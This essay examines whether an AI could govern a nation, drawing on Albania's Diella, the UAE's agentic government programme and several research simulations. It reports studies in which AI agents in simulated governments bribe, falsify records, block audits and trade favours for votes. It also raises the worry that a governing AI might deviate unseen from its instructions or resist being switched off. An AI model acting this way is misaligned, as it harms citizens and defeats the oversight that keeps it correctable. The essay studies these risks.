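# Could an AI Govern a Nation? Trust, Oversight and Human Control

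## What it would mean for an AI to govern a nation

An AI system would govern a nation if it made the decisions that belong to the state's executive, rather than advising the people who make them. The executive is the branch of government that carries out the laws that a legislature passes and courts interpret. It consists of a president, or a prime minister and cabinet, and the ministries and agencies below them. It collects taxes, pays benefits, issues permits and runs the police. Every political system has an executive, including dictatorships. Handing its work to software is a form of delegation, in which one party lets another decide in its name and keeps the right to take that power back. A governing AI is a system that holds this delegated power.

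### What an executive does

The American presidency is an example of the work done at the top of a government. The White House's *The Executive Branch* lists negotiating treaties, granting pardons and issuing executive orders, which direct officials or clarify how to apply existing laws. The National Constitution Center's *Info Brief Presidential Roles* also lists appointing officials and ambassadors, supervising the agencies that write regulations, proposing an annual budget and commanding the armed forces. In a parliamentary system, a cabinet does much the same work and needs the legislature's confidence to stay in office.

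Governing even a country of Sweden's size, with a little over 10 million people, takes a great many decisions. The cabinet decided 5,698 matters in 2025, about 23 per working day, according to the yearbook of Regeringskansliet, the office that prepares them. These included bills, instructions to agencies, grants and appeals. The yearbook also names 39 people whom the government appointed that year to head agencies, county administrations and universities. Agencies make far more decisions than the cabinet. For the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), 13 agencies reported 148 million decisions about individuals and companies in 2019. Software made 121 million of them from start to finish, some 330,000 a day, and none of that software used AI.

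Plain programs can do this because many of the decisions are rule-bound, meaning that the law leaves one right answer once the facts are known. Other decisions call for discretion, because the law leaves the official a choice. German law uses this distinction to limit automation, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany*, a survey of the country's rules on automated decisions. The general law on administrative procedure lets an authority issue a decision with no human involvement only if a specific legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", which is room to judge whether a loosely worded legal term fits the case. Broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registrations meet these conditions, but planning decisions don't, because somebody has to weigh competing interests.

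Some cases fall in between. How a statute applies may depend on whether there is a "prevailing public interest" in something. Courts can review the answer in full, so in law there is only one right answer, but German scholars writing in 2018 thought that no algorithm could find it. They presumably had in mind the deterministic programs that public authorities mostly use. A current language model will produce a fluent, reasoned opinion on the public interest in seconds, so the difficulty now is deciding whether anyone should act on it.

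The executive's tasks vary in how much discretion they require. Officials who administer taxes and licenses largely follow rules, while police officers do so much less because they have to assess each situation. Officials can calculate a person's pension with a formula, but deciding how much the country should spend on pensions requires judgment. Issuing orders, making appointments, conducting diplomacy and commanding the military are almost entirely discretionary. For example, a law can require the head of the statistics office to be a statistician, but someone still has to choose which statistician to appoint.

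### Four degrees of delegation

A state can give an AI four levels of responsibility for this work. At the lowest level, the AI advises. For example, police in some German states use software to forecast where crimes will cluster, and officers decide how to respond.

At the next level up, software makes administrative decisions under rules set in advance. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, issues automated decisions this way, with no person checking them as they are made. It does not use AI that learns for this. Officials handle any matter that needs individual assessment and any request for a review.

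At a higher degree, the AI decides subject to a human veto. Suppose a governing AI uses its discretion to order a port closed during a disease outbreak, and the closure takes effect at midnight unless the health minister blocks it. At the highest degree, the AI's decision is final, and no official can reverse the order. People might still be able to switch off the whole system, but they could not overrule its decision about the port.

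*The AI president* (Al Lily, 2024) instead distinguishes an AI Consultant, an AI Minister, an AI President and an AI Dictator by the level of responsibility, the voting system, and how binding the AI's decisions are. The four degrees described above differ only in how binding the decisions are. The breadth of the AI's remit matters too, since a final say over parking permits gives an AI less power than a say over the national budget that a minister can veto.

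Software that only advises can also end up making the decisions without any change in the law. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software drafts some decisions, and the officer in charge verifies and finalises each draft. The decision is legally the officer's, which is reasonable as long as the officer reads the draft. The European Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and landlords. As Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer recount, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision wherever it significantly determines a bank's refusal of credit, even though the bank makes the refusal. They also cite a commentator who complained about the ruling because it is fairly easy to establish whether a human was involved but harder to establish how much influence the human had.

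When governments speak of "AI in government", they usually mean AI that advises or administers. *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* (OECD, 2025) examined 200 examples across 11 functions of government and found them concentrated in public services and internal operations, with fewer in policymaking. The OECD warns that its sample is not representative, though larger databases from the European Union and Latin America show a broadly similar pattern. *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also describes most such systems as tools that inform decisions. Some projects aim to give AI a larger role. *AI in Government* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that in the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" intended to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules.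 Albania has given an AI system named Diella the title of minister, and the United Arab Emirates has its own programme. The question of whether an AI could govern a nation concerns these larger roles, in which software exercises discretion and its decisions stand unless a person overrules them, or cannot be overruled at all.

### AI agents and the people who watch them

AI agents make the question more than hypothetical. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools with little human input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the system takes in information about its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the result, repeating until it reaches the goal or exhausts its budget. Today the reasoning usually comes from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A chatbot asked how to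 shorten hospital waiting lists writes an answer and stops, whereas an agent with the right access could pull the health ministry's records, draft a transfer of funds between two regions, submit it, check the waiting lists a month later and draft another transfer.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, counts a system as an agent only if it can take a broad objective, such as "make money", and break it into subgoals by itself. Traficom's software, by contrast, applies rules that people wrote beforehand. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that because agents plan and adapt to context, their work begins to look less like following a procedure and more like the craft of governing. But most agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, and they still depend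 on people at some point.

Engineers have long graded how much a machine does alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Two everyday terms cover most of what matters for government. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as the PRH officer does. "Human on the loop" means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene.

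*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out a newer scale with five levels, and the top two come close to these terms. At the "approver" level, the agent works alone but stops to ask when it fails, when the risk is high or when a step needs consent, so the person is in the loop for only some decisions. At the "observer" level, the person can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other way to take part. For these two levels, the paper lists as open questions how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless and what happens after somebody presses the switch. The second question is more pressing when the switch removes a government's executive than when it stops a coding assistant.

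### An invented country

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, an AI runs the executive. Each day it issues 100,000 administrative decisions and drafts 20 cabinet-level orders. Fifty technicians review its work, and a small group has the authority to switch it off. The AI has no link to the armed forces, so military command is the only executive task that stays with people. The term "supervised arrangement" refers to this combination of monitoring, an off switch and separation from weapons.

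The workload is realistic. Swedish agencies already issue more than three times as many automated decisions a day, and the Swedish cabinet handles slightly more business. But Sweden has no AI that exercises discretion in the small decisions and proposes the large ones.

Fifty reviewers for 100,000 decisions means 2,000 decisions each, or about 14 seconds per decision in an eight-hour day with no breaks. At that pace the technicians cannot be in the loop. They can only be on the loop, sampling some decisions and looking for odd patterns in the rest. Fifty people could read all 20 orders with care, but their expertise is technical. They may be able to tell whether the software malfunctioned while it drafted an order to cut fuel subsidies, but that gives them no special standing to say whether the country should cut them. The country's place among the four degrees therefore depends on what happens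 to a draft order. The AI decides subject to a veto if somebody entitled to refuse the draft really considers it, but it decides finally if the signature is a formality, whatever the constitution provides.

### Why some people want it and others do not

The most obvious attraction of using AI in government is speed. The Swedish National Audit Office found that automation gave people faster decisions without raising administrative costs. Schneier and Sanders, who are otherwise scathing about the Department of Government Efficiency, think AI could do the preliminary reading of American disability claims. They estimate that 30,000 people a year die waiting for a review.

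Supporters also point to consistency. In the Swedish agencies, every case goes through the same automatic checks, which the auditors credited with making treatment more equal. Engin and colleagues, who oppose delegating certain decisions, concede that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. A program also has no personal debts or relatives seeking government contracts, so it lacks these motives for corruption.

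The last attraction of an AI government is that it would replace politicians, whom many people distrust. A 2023 OECD survey, quoted in an eolas Magazine report on AI in the public sector, found that 44 per cent of people across the countries it covered had low or no trust in their national government. To them, an AI might look like an improvement even if it weren't wise. Al Lily goes further and suggests that an AI leader's intelligence and rationality could bring peace and prosperity.

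But mistakes at this scale can affect many people. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) examined the decisions that set the income used to calculate sickness and parental benefits. Sweden's social insurance agency makes about nine million of these decisions a year. Benefits are too low in around 40,000 cases, or roughly one in 225, mainly because applicants confirm old information and the agency does little checking. At the same rate, the invented country would underpay about 440 people a day, and a more capable decision-maker would do no better if it relied on the same outdated records. Australia's Robodebt scheme was a much worse failure. Officials progressively removed human review from automated debt notices, and hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful.

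Other critics ask whose purposes the system would serve. A significant drawback of an AI leader, according to Al Lily, is that its programmer's capabilities and intentions will always limit it. Schneier and Sanders argue that when partisans use an AI to revise regulations, it is their agent and cannot be a neutral analyst. If that is right, people who distrust politicians ought also to distrust whoever configures the machine.

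Engin and colleagues argue that a human must make any decision involving fundamental rights, coercion or irreversible harm, however good an AI's decisions might be, because only a human can bear responsibility and face removal from office. A related objection is that even an excellent AI would lack legitimacy, the right to rule.

The remaining worries concern the safeguards. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it sufficiently. The invented country's technicians would be likely to do this with only 14 seconds for each decision. The AI might depart from its instructions in ways that reviewers miss, or act to avoid being switched off. It might also do harm without any weapon, through the budget or the police. After some years, the small body that can switch the AI off might find that nobody remembers how to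 run the tax office without it.

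## Delegation: what Albania and the United Arab Emirates have handed to AI

A government delegates to an AI in name when it gives the software a title or announces that the software will hold some power. It delegates in fact when the software exercises that power, for example by granting a company a permit without an official's decision. Either can happen without the other. Swedish agencies let software make millions of decisions a year without calling any of it a minister. Albania appointed an AI minister to clean up government contracting, but a year later the system for doing so was still in development.

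To tell the two apart, it helps to take a single decision and ask who could have changed the outcome. If an official only had to click to approve it, or never saw the case, some power has moved to the software, regardless of job titles. Whether the law lets a minister hand over that power is a separate question of accountability.

### Albania's minister for artificial intelligence

Albania offers about 95 per cent of its government services through an online portal called e-Albania. In late 2023 AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, added a virtual assistant to answer questions about these services. Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, describes the project in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), an American radio interview. AKSHI built the assistant with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. It later named the assistant Diella, Albanian for "sun", and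 gave it the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha. Since April 2025 people have been able to ask Diella for documents such as a marriage certificate and receive them within seconds, with a digital seal.

Diella was already doing some delegated work before it became a minister. The work is rule-bound, since the civil register either records a marriage or doesn't. It is the same kind of administrative automation that Sweden and Finland already have.

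In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced a much bigger job for Diella. It would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts, and the tenders would become "100%" free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report. Corruption in procurement has long complicated Albania's attempt to join the European Union. Choosing between bids usually takes discretion, so Rama's promise, read literally, gave Diella one of the two highest degrees of delegation, in which its awards would either be final or stand unless a person blocked them. The government gave no details of human oversight, so it is hard to say which he meant.

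Albania's parliament ratified the new government on 18 September 2025, after watching a recorded video in which Diella's avatar, in traditional dress, promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption. A year later, the Spanish news agency EFE reported, in an article carried by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, that Diella, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, had no building, staff or budget of its own. The government had also never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

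Weeks after the appointment, Kaso described a much more modest job than Rama had. AKSHI planned to use AI to draft tender terms, propose eligibility criteria for bidders, and estimate a price ceiling from past contracts and from tax and customs data. Kaso told WBUR that the human who accepts Diella's suggestions would always remain responsible. This makes Diella's role advisory, the lowest degree of delegation. Its advice could still matter a good deal, because whoever writes the eligibility criteria can exclude a bidder before anyone compares prices.

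Albanian law does not settle how far the delegation may go. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the European Movement Albania, examined the 2024 amendments to the procurement law. The amendments allow AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic purchasing and auctions, automate the freezing and unfreezing of a tender after a complaint, and monitor how contractors perform. These uses do not include choosing the winner. The automatic freeze comes closest to delegation, since it could halt a tender without an official's decision. The amendments don't specify which institution is liable when something goes wrong. Brojka also understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement, in which case the AI minister would be a separate program from the software that works on tenders.

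AKSHI itself is now under criminal investigation. According to ABC Color, Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime allege that officials there rigged tenders in return for bribes, for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The agency's director general and two business owners with ties to technology companies are among the accused, and the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. No court has convicted any of the accused, and investigators have found no sign that anyone used Diella for wrongdoing.

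The case is still relevant to the promise of incorruptible tenders. The people who maintain the software control its instructions and data, and they can have motives for corruption. Brojka adds that even honest staff could reproduce old corruption by accident. If they train a system on past tenders without removing the rigged ones, it may learn to select the companies that used to win through bribery, and the result will look impartial.

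The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for decisions Diella may take. It argues that the constitution allows only real people in the government and that an algorithm cannot bear criminal liability. The question still mostly concerns future decisions. In September 2026 the head of the Public Procurement Agency, Reida Kashta, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

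The actress Bisha has also gone to court, saying she agreed to lend her face to an online assistant but never to a minister. The title she objects to was the main change in September 2025. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told EFE that Diella is essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

### Gjoni, and a promise of manual checks

In November 2026 Prime Minister Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which is to join Diella and concentrate on certain procurement processes. According to the Albanian news site Albeu, he also said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process, because it would remain "manually auditable" and would not be "closed off on Diella's screen". He had given no such assurance a year earlier, and he conceded that this differed from the original idea.

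The right to inspect an award guards against hidden decisions if bidders can understand the documents, but it doesn't let them reverse the award. Rama did not say whether Diella and Gjoni would choose the winners, or who could overturn their choice. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a plan in which the AI analyses risks and prepares documents, while Diella keeps a virtual file on each business so that companies don't have to gather papers for every bid. Officials could still choose the winners under this plan.

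The government's dates for introducing AI into procurement are confusing. In March 2026 Rama said that the reform should be complete by 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed for the autumn of "next year" in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice. On 7 October 2026 she announced that use would begin "within autumn", according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). Her two statements agree if the notice dates from 2025 but are a year apart if it dates from 2026. Since Rama was still saying in November that Gjoni would appear "soon", 2027 looks like the more realistic date for AI to be used in many real tenders.

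Diella handles many requests today, but its tasks are modest. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports figures from a video message in the avatar's voice. According to the message, Diella has handled more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and helped issue more than 160,000 sealed documents. That is about one document for every 19 interactions, so most interactions are presumably questions and guidance. A version released in November 2026 lets people describe what they need in ordinary language and handles about 20,000 interactions a day. Procurement is described in the same message as a new task.

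Diella's place among the four degrees therefore depends on the task. On e-Albania it handles routine administration under fixed rules. In procurement, Rama first promised that it would make decisions, while Kaso described it as an adviser. By September 2026, officials had a specification.

### The Emirati programme

The United Arab Emirates has made a much larger commitment than Albania. It also began by giving AI a place at the top of government. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* records the June 2025 announcement that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026.

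On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, went further and announced that the federal government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, says the move is "for autonomous execution and decision-making". In a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, the prime minister wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". Some bodies have set higher targets. The business news site Zawya reports that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75 per cent of its operations, services and specialised functions, and the Presidential Court 75 per cent of its services.

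It is unclear what counts towards the half, so the percentage alone does not show how much power the government has handed over. In April the government spoke of autonomous decision-making. The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November 2026 aims instead for "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50 per cent of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An office whose staff consult an AI assistant and then decide for themselves could meet the November wording, but would hardly meet April's. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that half is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, particularly simple ones in high volume, but that trust and accountability still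 constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Officials insist that people remain in charge. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, who chairs the task force, says that agentic AI "does not replace people" and makes them more capable. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) describes teams in every federal body, each led by the body's minister or head, and a programme to train 80,000 employees. However, the government has said it will assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the new standards. This gives them a reason to be impatient with human checks that slow an agent down, even where they are free to keep them.

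### What is announced and what is running

The federal government launched its first four agents in May 2026. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), one supports procurement teams, one helps verify and review tax data, one gives customer-service staff quicker access to information, and one manages IT services and assists technical teams. They mainly assist officials. The tax agent would have more power if its findings determined whom the authorities audit or how much tax people owe, but nothing in the article indicates that they do.

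Much of the rest was still being prepared in the autumn. In the first phase, the government trained staff, assessed services and chose priorities, leaving many projects to be implemented in the next phase, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian summary of a state agency report from September. The Cabinet did not approve FedAI, the shared platform on which federal bodies are to build and run their agents, until November. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 companies and other partners joined FedAI two days later. Mira, an assistant through which people will request federal services in their own words, is due in March 2027.

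Individual emirates, which have governments of their own, are further along. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) surveys services already in use. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments before they expire, without a request. In Ajman, an AI agent renewed a trade licence for the first time in July. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it converted 16 of its 21 services in less than 90 days, 13 of them using a framework for reconciling payments.

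These are cases of actual delegation, because the software completes the transaction. Most also look rule-bound, since a licence holder who has paid the fee and kept the right documents should get the renewal. The claim that TAMM "processes 95% of requests using AI" is harder to interpret, because the AI might be reading a form, answering a question or granting a permit, and only granting a permit is a decision. WAM's survey also states that human oversight remains "where required", but does not specify where that is.

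The system closest to executive power serves the UAE Cabinet. In September 2026 the Cabinet approved 32 specialised AI advisers, which analyse policies and legislation, estimate their economic and social effects and make recommendations. It also approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions "within a governed framework, supported by agentic AI technologies" (WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages*, 2026). If "supported" means that software prepares the text and ministers deliberate, this is advice. If it means that decisions are issued once the software clears them and no minister objects, the Cabinet has moved from deciding to holding a veto. The announcement doesn't specify which, and its stated aim of continuity of work and swift decision-making is consistent with both. The difference matters more here than in passport renewal because Cabinet decisions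 are discretionary and affect the whole country.

### Who may check the agents?

The most detailed oversight rules that officials have described publicly concern the treatment of customers. In August 2026 the programme's national committee issued a guide for federal services. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026), the guide requires an agent to explain the steps of a transaction and get the customer's approval before acting. The customer must be able to object or ask for a correction, and a human employee takes over exceptional cases. Customer approval helps protect against unwanted transactions, but it can't replace an official's approval, because a person applying for a permit can't judge on the state's behalf whether to grant it.

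In October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said that every federal agent has to connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that people and other AI systems audit the agents continuously. Officials have also sorted services by how much harm an error could do, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. About 70 per cent can tolerate some AI, and the other 30 per cent are too risky to consider for now. To reach its target of half, the government would have to convert about seven in ten of the services that passed. The Presidential Court's 75 per cent is higher than the 70 per cent that passed across the government, so it will have to be less cautious than the rest unless its services are less risky than average.

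Al Olama also drew a red line at decisions that affect a person's livelihood, which no agent may make. Passport renewals are acceptable, the minister says in Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). This limit would be far stricter than one would expect from the 70 per cent figure. People depend on trade licences and work permits for their livelihoods, and a mistaken tax assessment can close a shop. Perhaps the government means that agents may approve such cases but never refuse them, which would be a sensible rule. It has not said so, and Ajman's agent already renews trade licences, though it belongs to the emirate rather than the federal government.

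In *Beware of Government by AI*, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the Emirati plan reckless. They point to the Netherlands, where a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. They fear that an agent could freeze a mother's benefits or refuse a migrant worker's residency renewal, with no human to appeal to. Their best argument is that an agent can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's error harms one person. They were writing in April, before Al Olama described the exclusions. If those exclusions hold, benefits should fall outside the programme. Residency renewal is a harder case, because the paperwork resembles a passport renewal but a refused worker can lose their job.

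Reports of the October event disagree about who accepted responsibility for errors. Gulf News reports Al Olama as saying that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible when it harms a citizen. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes almost the same words to Gabon's digital minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, who sat on the same panel. WAM had every reason to credit its own country's minister, so its version is probably right, which would make the statement weak evidence of Emirati policy. Al Olama promotes the programme and also leads the body that polices it. He chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which sets standards for AI and ensures compliance across the federal government, according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces formation of UAE's AI and data authority* (2026).

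### Bulgaria's robot advisers

Bulgaria has given AI a smaller role and defined it more precisely. Its minister of innovation and digital transformation, Ivan Vasilev, set up an informal advisory council made up entirely of AI systems, and invited a humanoid robot named Robert to be its first member. The council offers analyses, scenarios and questions on long-term subjects such as the labour market and education. The ministry says the council does not replace its human experts, and that decisions and responsibility rest entirely with people. When asked whether it was following Albania, the ministry said it wasn't looking for robots to hold public office.

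Diella's title far outranks Robert's, but neither system has yet been shown to decide anything in procurement, where Albania promised the most. The Emirati Cabinet's 32 advisers formally have the same degree of power as Robert, since all of them only recommend. But Robert speaks to an experimental forum that a minister can ignore without consequence, while the Emirati advisers assess the subjects that come before the Cabinet, in a government that rewards its ministers for using AI. The Emirati advisers are the most likely of these systems to come to govern without anyone announcing it, because ministers could keep every formal power and still get used to accepting what the software recommends.

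## Trust: can an AI decide well and stay within its instructions?

Relying on something means expecting it to work, while trusting someone means expecting them to pursue your interests when you aren't watching. A minister relies on a payroll program to get salaries right but has to trust the deputy who runs the ministry during a month's leave, because the deputy will face cases nobody foresaw and could use them to hand contracts to friends. People mostly need only to rely on the software in Swedish and Finnish agencies, since it applies rules that people wrote. They would also need to trust a governing AI, because it has discretion and the fifty technicians in the invented country can't properly check most of what it does.

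Some philosophers reserve the word "trust" for beings that can feel goodwill, and on that view nobody can trust software. Whatever word they use, a state still has to decide whether to give an AI power that it could misuse without being observed.

Trust in a governing AI is warranted when its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, have good reasons to believe it is competent and aligned, and some way to verify both. Competence is the ability to decide well, and alignment is the degree to which the system pursues the aims its principals intend. Competence is easier to check because people can compare a forecast with what happened, whereas a system that behaves well in a test may behave differently when it isn't being watched.

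### Forecasting policy and dividing resources

An executive that bans or taxes something has to predict who will be affected. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models do this for real policies on AI. It contains 1,233 laws, bills and other official instruments, linked to public records of what followed. For each policy, a model predicts whether it will be adopted, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each one. The test cases date from 2024 or later.

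Given only a bill's text, the model predicted adoption less accurately than a simple statistical rule that used only the bill's jurisdiction. The model scored 0.80 on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on measures that passed and on measures that failed, while the rule scored 0.86. Guessing "passed" every time would score 0.5. The model's score rose to 0.89 when the researchers added dated events from before the decision.

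Models did worse at naming the actors a policy would affect. Without extra training, the best score was 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both omissions and false alarms lower the score. A small model trained on past records scored 0.62. Predicting whether a policy would help or harm an affected actor was easier, with a score of 0.77 without extra training. An AI like this might correctly predict that closing a port will hurt shipping companies but overlook the pharmacies that depend on the port for medicine.

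These scores probably understate what current models can do. The main forecaster was a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021. Le and colleagues chose an old model because a newer one's training data might have included the outcomes it was supposed to predict. Testing a newer model on events that haven't happened yet avoids this problem, and they have set aside 68 predictions to check after the current US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

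Governments also have to divide scarce resources among people. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 models assigned tasks, which count as job opportunities, to 12 smaller AI systems with very different abilities. Assigning every task to the strongest systems gets the most done for the cost but leaves the others with nothing. The overall score multiplies efficiency, which is the number of successes divided by the cost, by equality. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every system receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one system receives everything.

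The best model, a version of the Chinese system DeepSeek-V3, scored 30.1. OpenAI's GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, came last with 18.0. Picking a worker at random scored 27.6, which was better than 15 of the models. Two simple rules beat all 20 models. Giving each task to the worker who had received the fewest tasks scored 36.5, and choosing among the workers with the best record so far scored 31.2.

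Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean utilitarian, meaning that they favour total output over equal shares. But the models seem to have produced a lot of inequality for fairly little output. No model reached an efficiency above 70, while the rule that favoured the best workers reached 122. The models may have been handicapped by seeing only the last three turns of history, whereas the rules used a running tally.

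Better records would fix that problem, but how much output a society should give up for equality would still be a political choice. A different formula for weighing the two would reorder the leaderboard. The models' own balance was also easy to shift, since adding threats or temptations to the prompt could push them towards fairer and less efficient allocations.

Newer models have overtaken most of the models tested in these two benchmarks, so a government would need to repeat such tests on the model it planned to use.

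### Conduct in office

A capable official can still take bribes. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, looked for similar behaviour in simulated governments, where AI agents played institutions such as the treasury, the central bank and parliament. The researchers wrote three government templates. The "communist" template concentrates power in a party leadership and a planning authority. The "socialist" one has an elected parliament, a constitutional court and formal roles for labour bodies. The "federal" one separates the executive, legislature and courts, as the United States does. The researchers stress that these settings are stylised and don't support conclusions about real countries.

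A separate AI model checked the transcripts for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. Human annotators read 200 passages without seeing the model's results. They agreed with about 82 per cent of its findings of abuse, and the model flagged 74 per cent of the passages they considered corrupt.

A simulation counted as a failure if the judge found even one sufficiently serious abuse. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role, 10 per cent of the socialist runs, 40 per cent of the communist runs and 80 per cent of the federal runs failed. For GPT-5 mini the figures were 30, 88 and 75 per cent. One small model from Alibaba's Qwen family failed every time under all three templates.

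Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of the government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. If they are right, that is encouraging for the supervised arrangement, because people know more about redesigning institutions than about changing a model's dispositions. But most combinations of model and government had only ten runs, so Claude's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 98 per cent in the federal template, and from almost zero to 45 per cent in the socialist one.

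The federal template also has the most agents, 28 compared with 23 and 21 in the other two, so the judge may have more text in which to find a single bad passage. The choice of model mattered too, since failure rates in the socialist template alone ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. Separating powers on paper does not seem enough to keep AI officials honest.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied a simpler temptation in a game where five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns only 0.32 tokens to its contributor. Each agent earns most by contributing nothing, but the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. One agent is the manager and can reward and punish the others. In most versions,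 the group elects a manager every five rounds.

When the manager's role was unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered private favours in exchange for votes. When it paid a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did so too, and GPT-4o was the only one of the six models that never did. With the salary, Claude's offers rose from 20.0 to 23.8 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), and Qwen's from 12.0 to 26.0. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made far fewer. Elections did little to discipline the managers. Single-model groups never replaced theirs in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48.

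Calling all of this corruption would be too harsh. The researchers had told every agent to maximise its own earnings, and the rules permitted private messages, so an agent that traded favours for votes was pursuing its assigned goal. Claude's groups also earned the most overall. It is worrying, though, that a small salary was enough to change how three of the models behaved. A ministry that tested a model only when it had nothing to gain would have missed this. The smaller differences could be noise, because each setup had five trials and the paper gives no estimates of variance.

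Elections worked much better in another simulation. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents harvested a shared resource that regrows, like fish in a lake, but runs out if they take too much. Electing leaders with competing policies raised the groups' welfare by 55.4 per cent and their survival time by 128.6 per cent. The voters mostly chose candidates who had been instructed to value the group's returns. In the token game, every candidate was instructed to enrich itself, so voters had no such option.

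### Five simulated towns

The corruption study and the token game were both short, but the company Emergence AI let agents run for 15 days in simulated towns, each with a town hall, a police station and a constitution. Residents could pass laws with 70 per cent support. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software made all three possible. Each town had ten residents with the same set of roles, and the towns differed only in their underlying models.

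The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The survivor numbers also appear in *Emergence World*, a paper by the company's researchers (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026).

| Model running the residents | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

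The Grok town destroyed itself in about four days. The GPT-5 mini town illustrates why a governing AI needs competence as well as alignment. It had almost no crime, but its residents failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and all of them died within a week.

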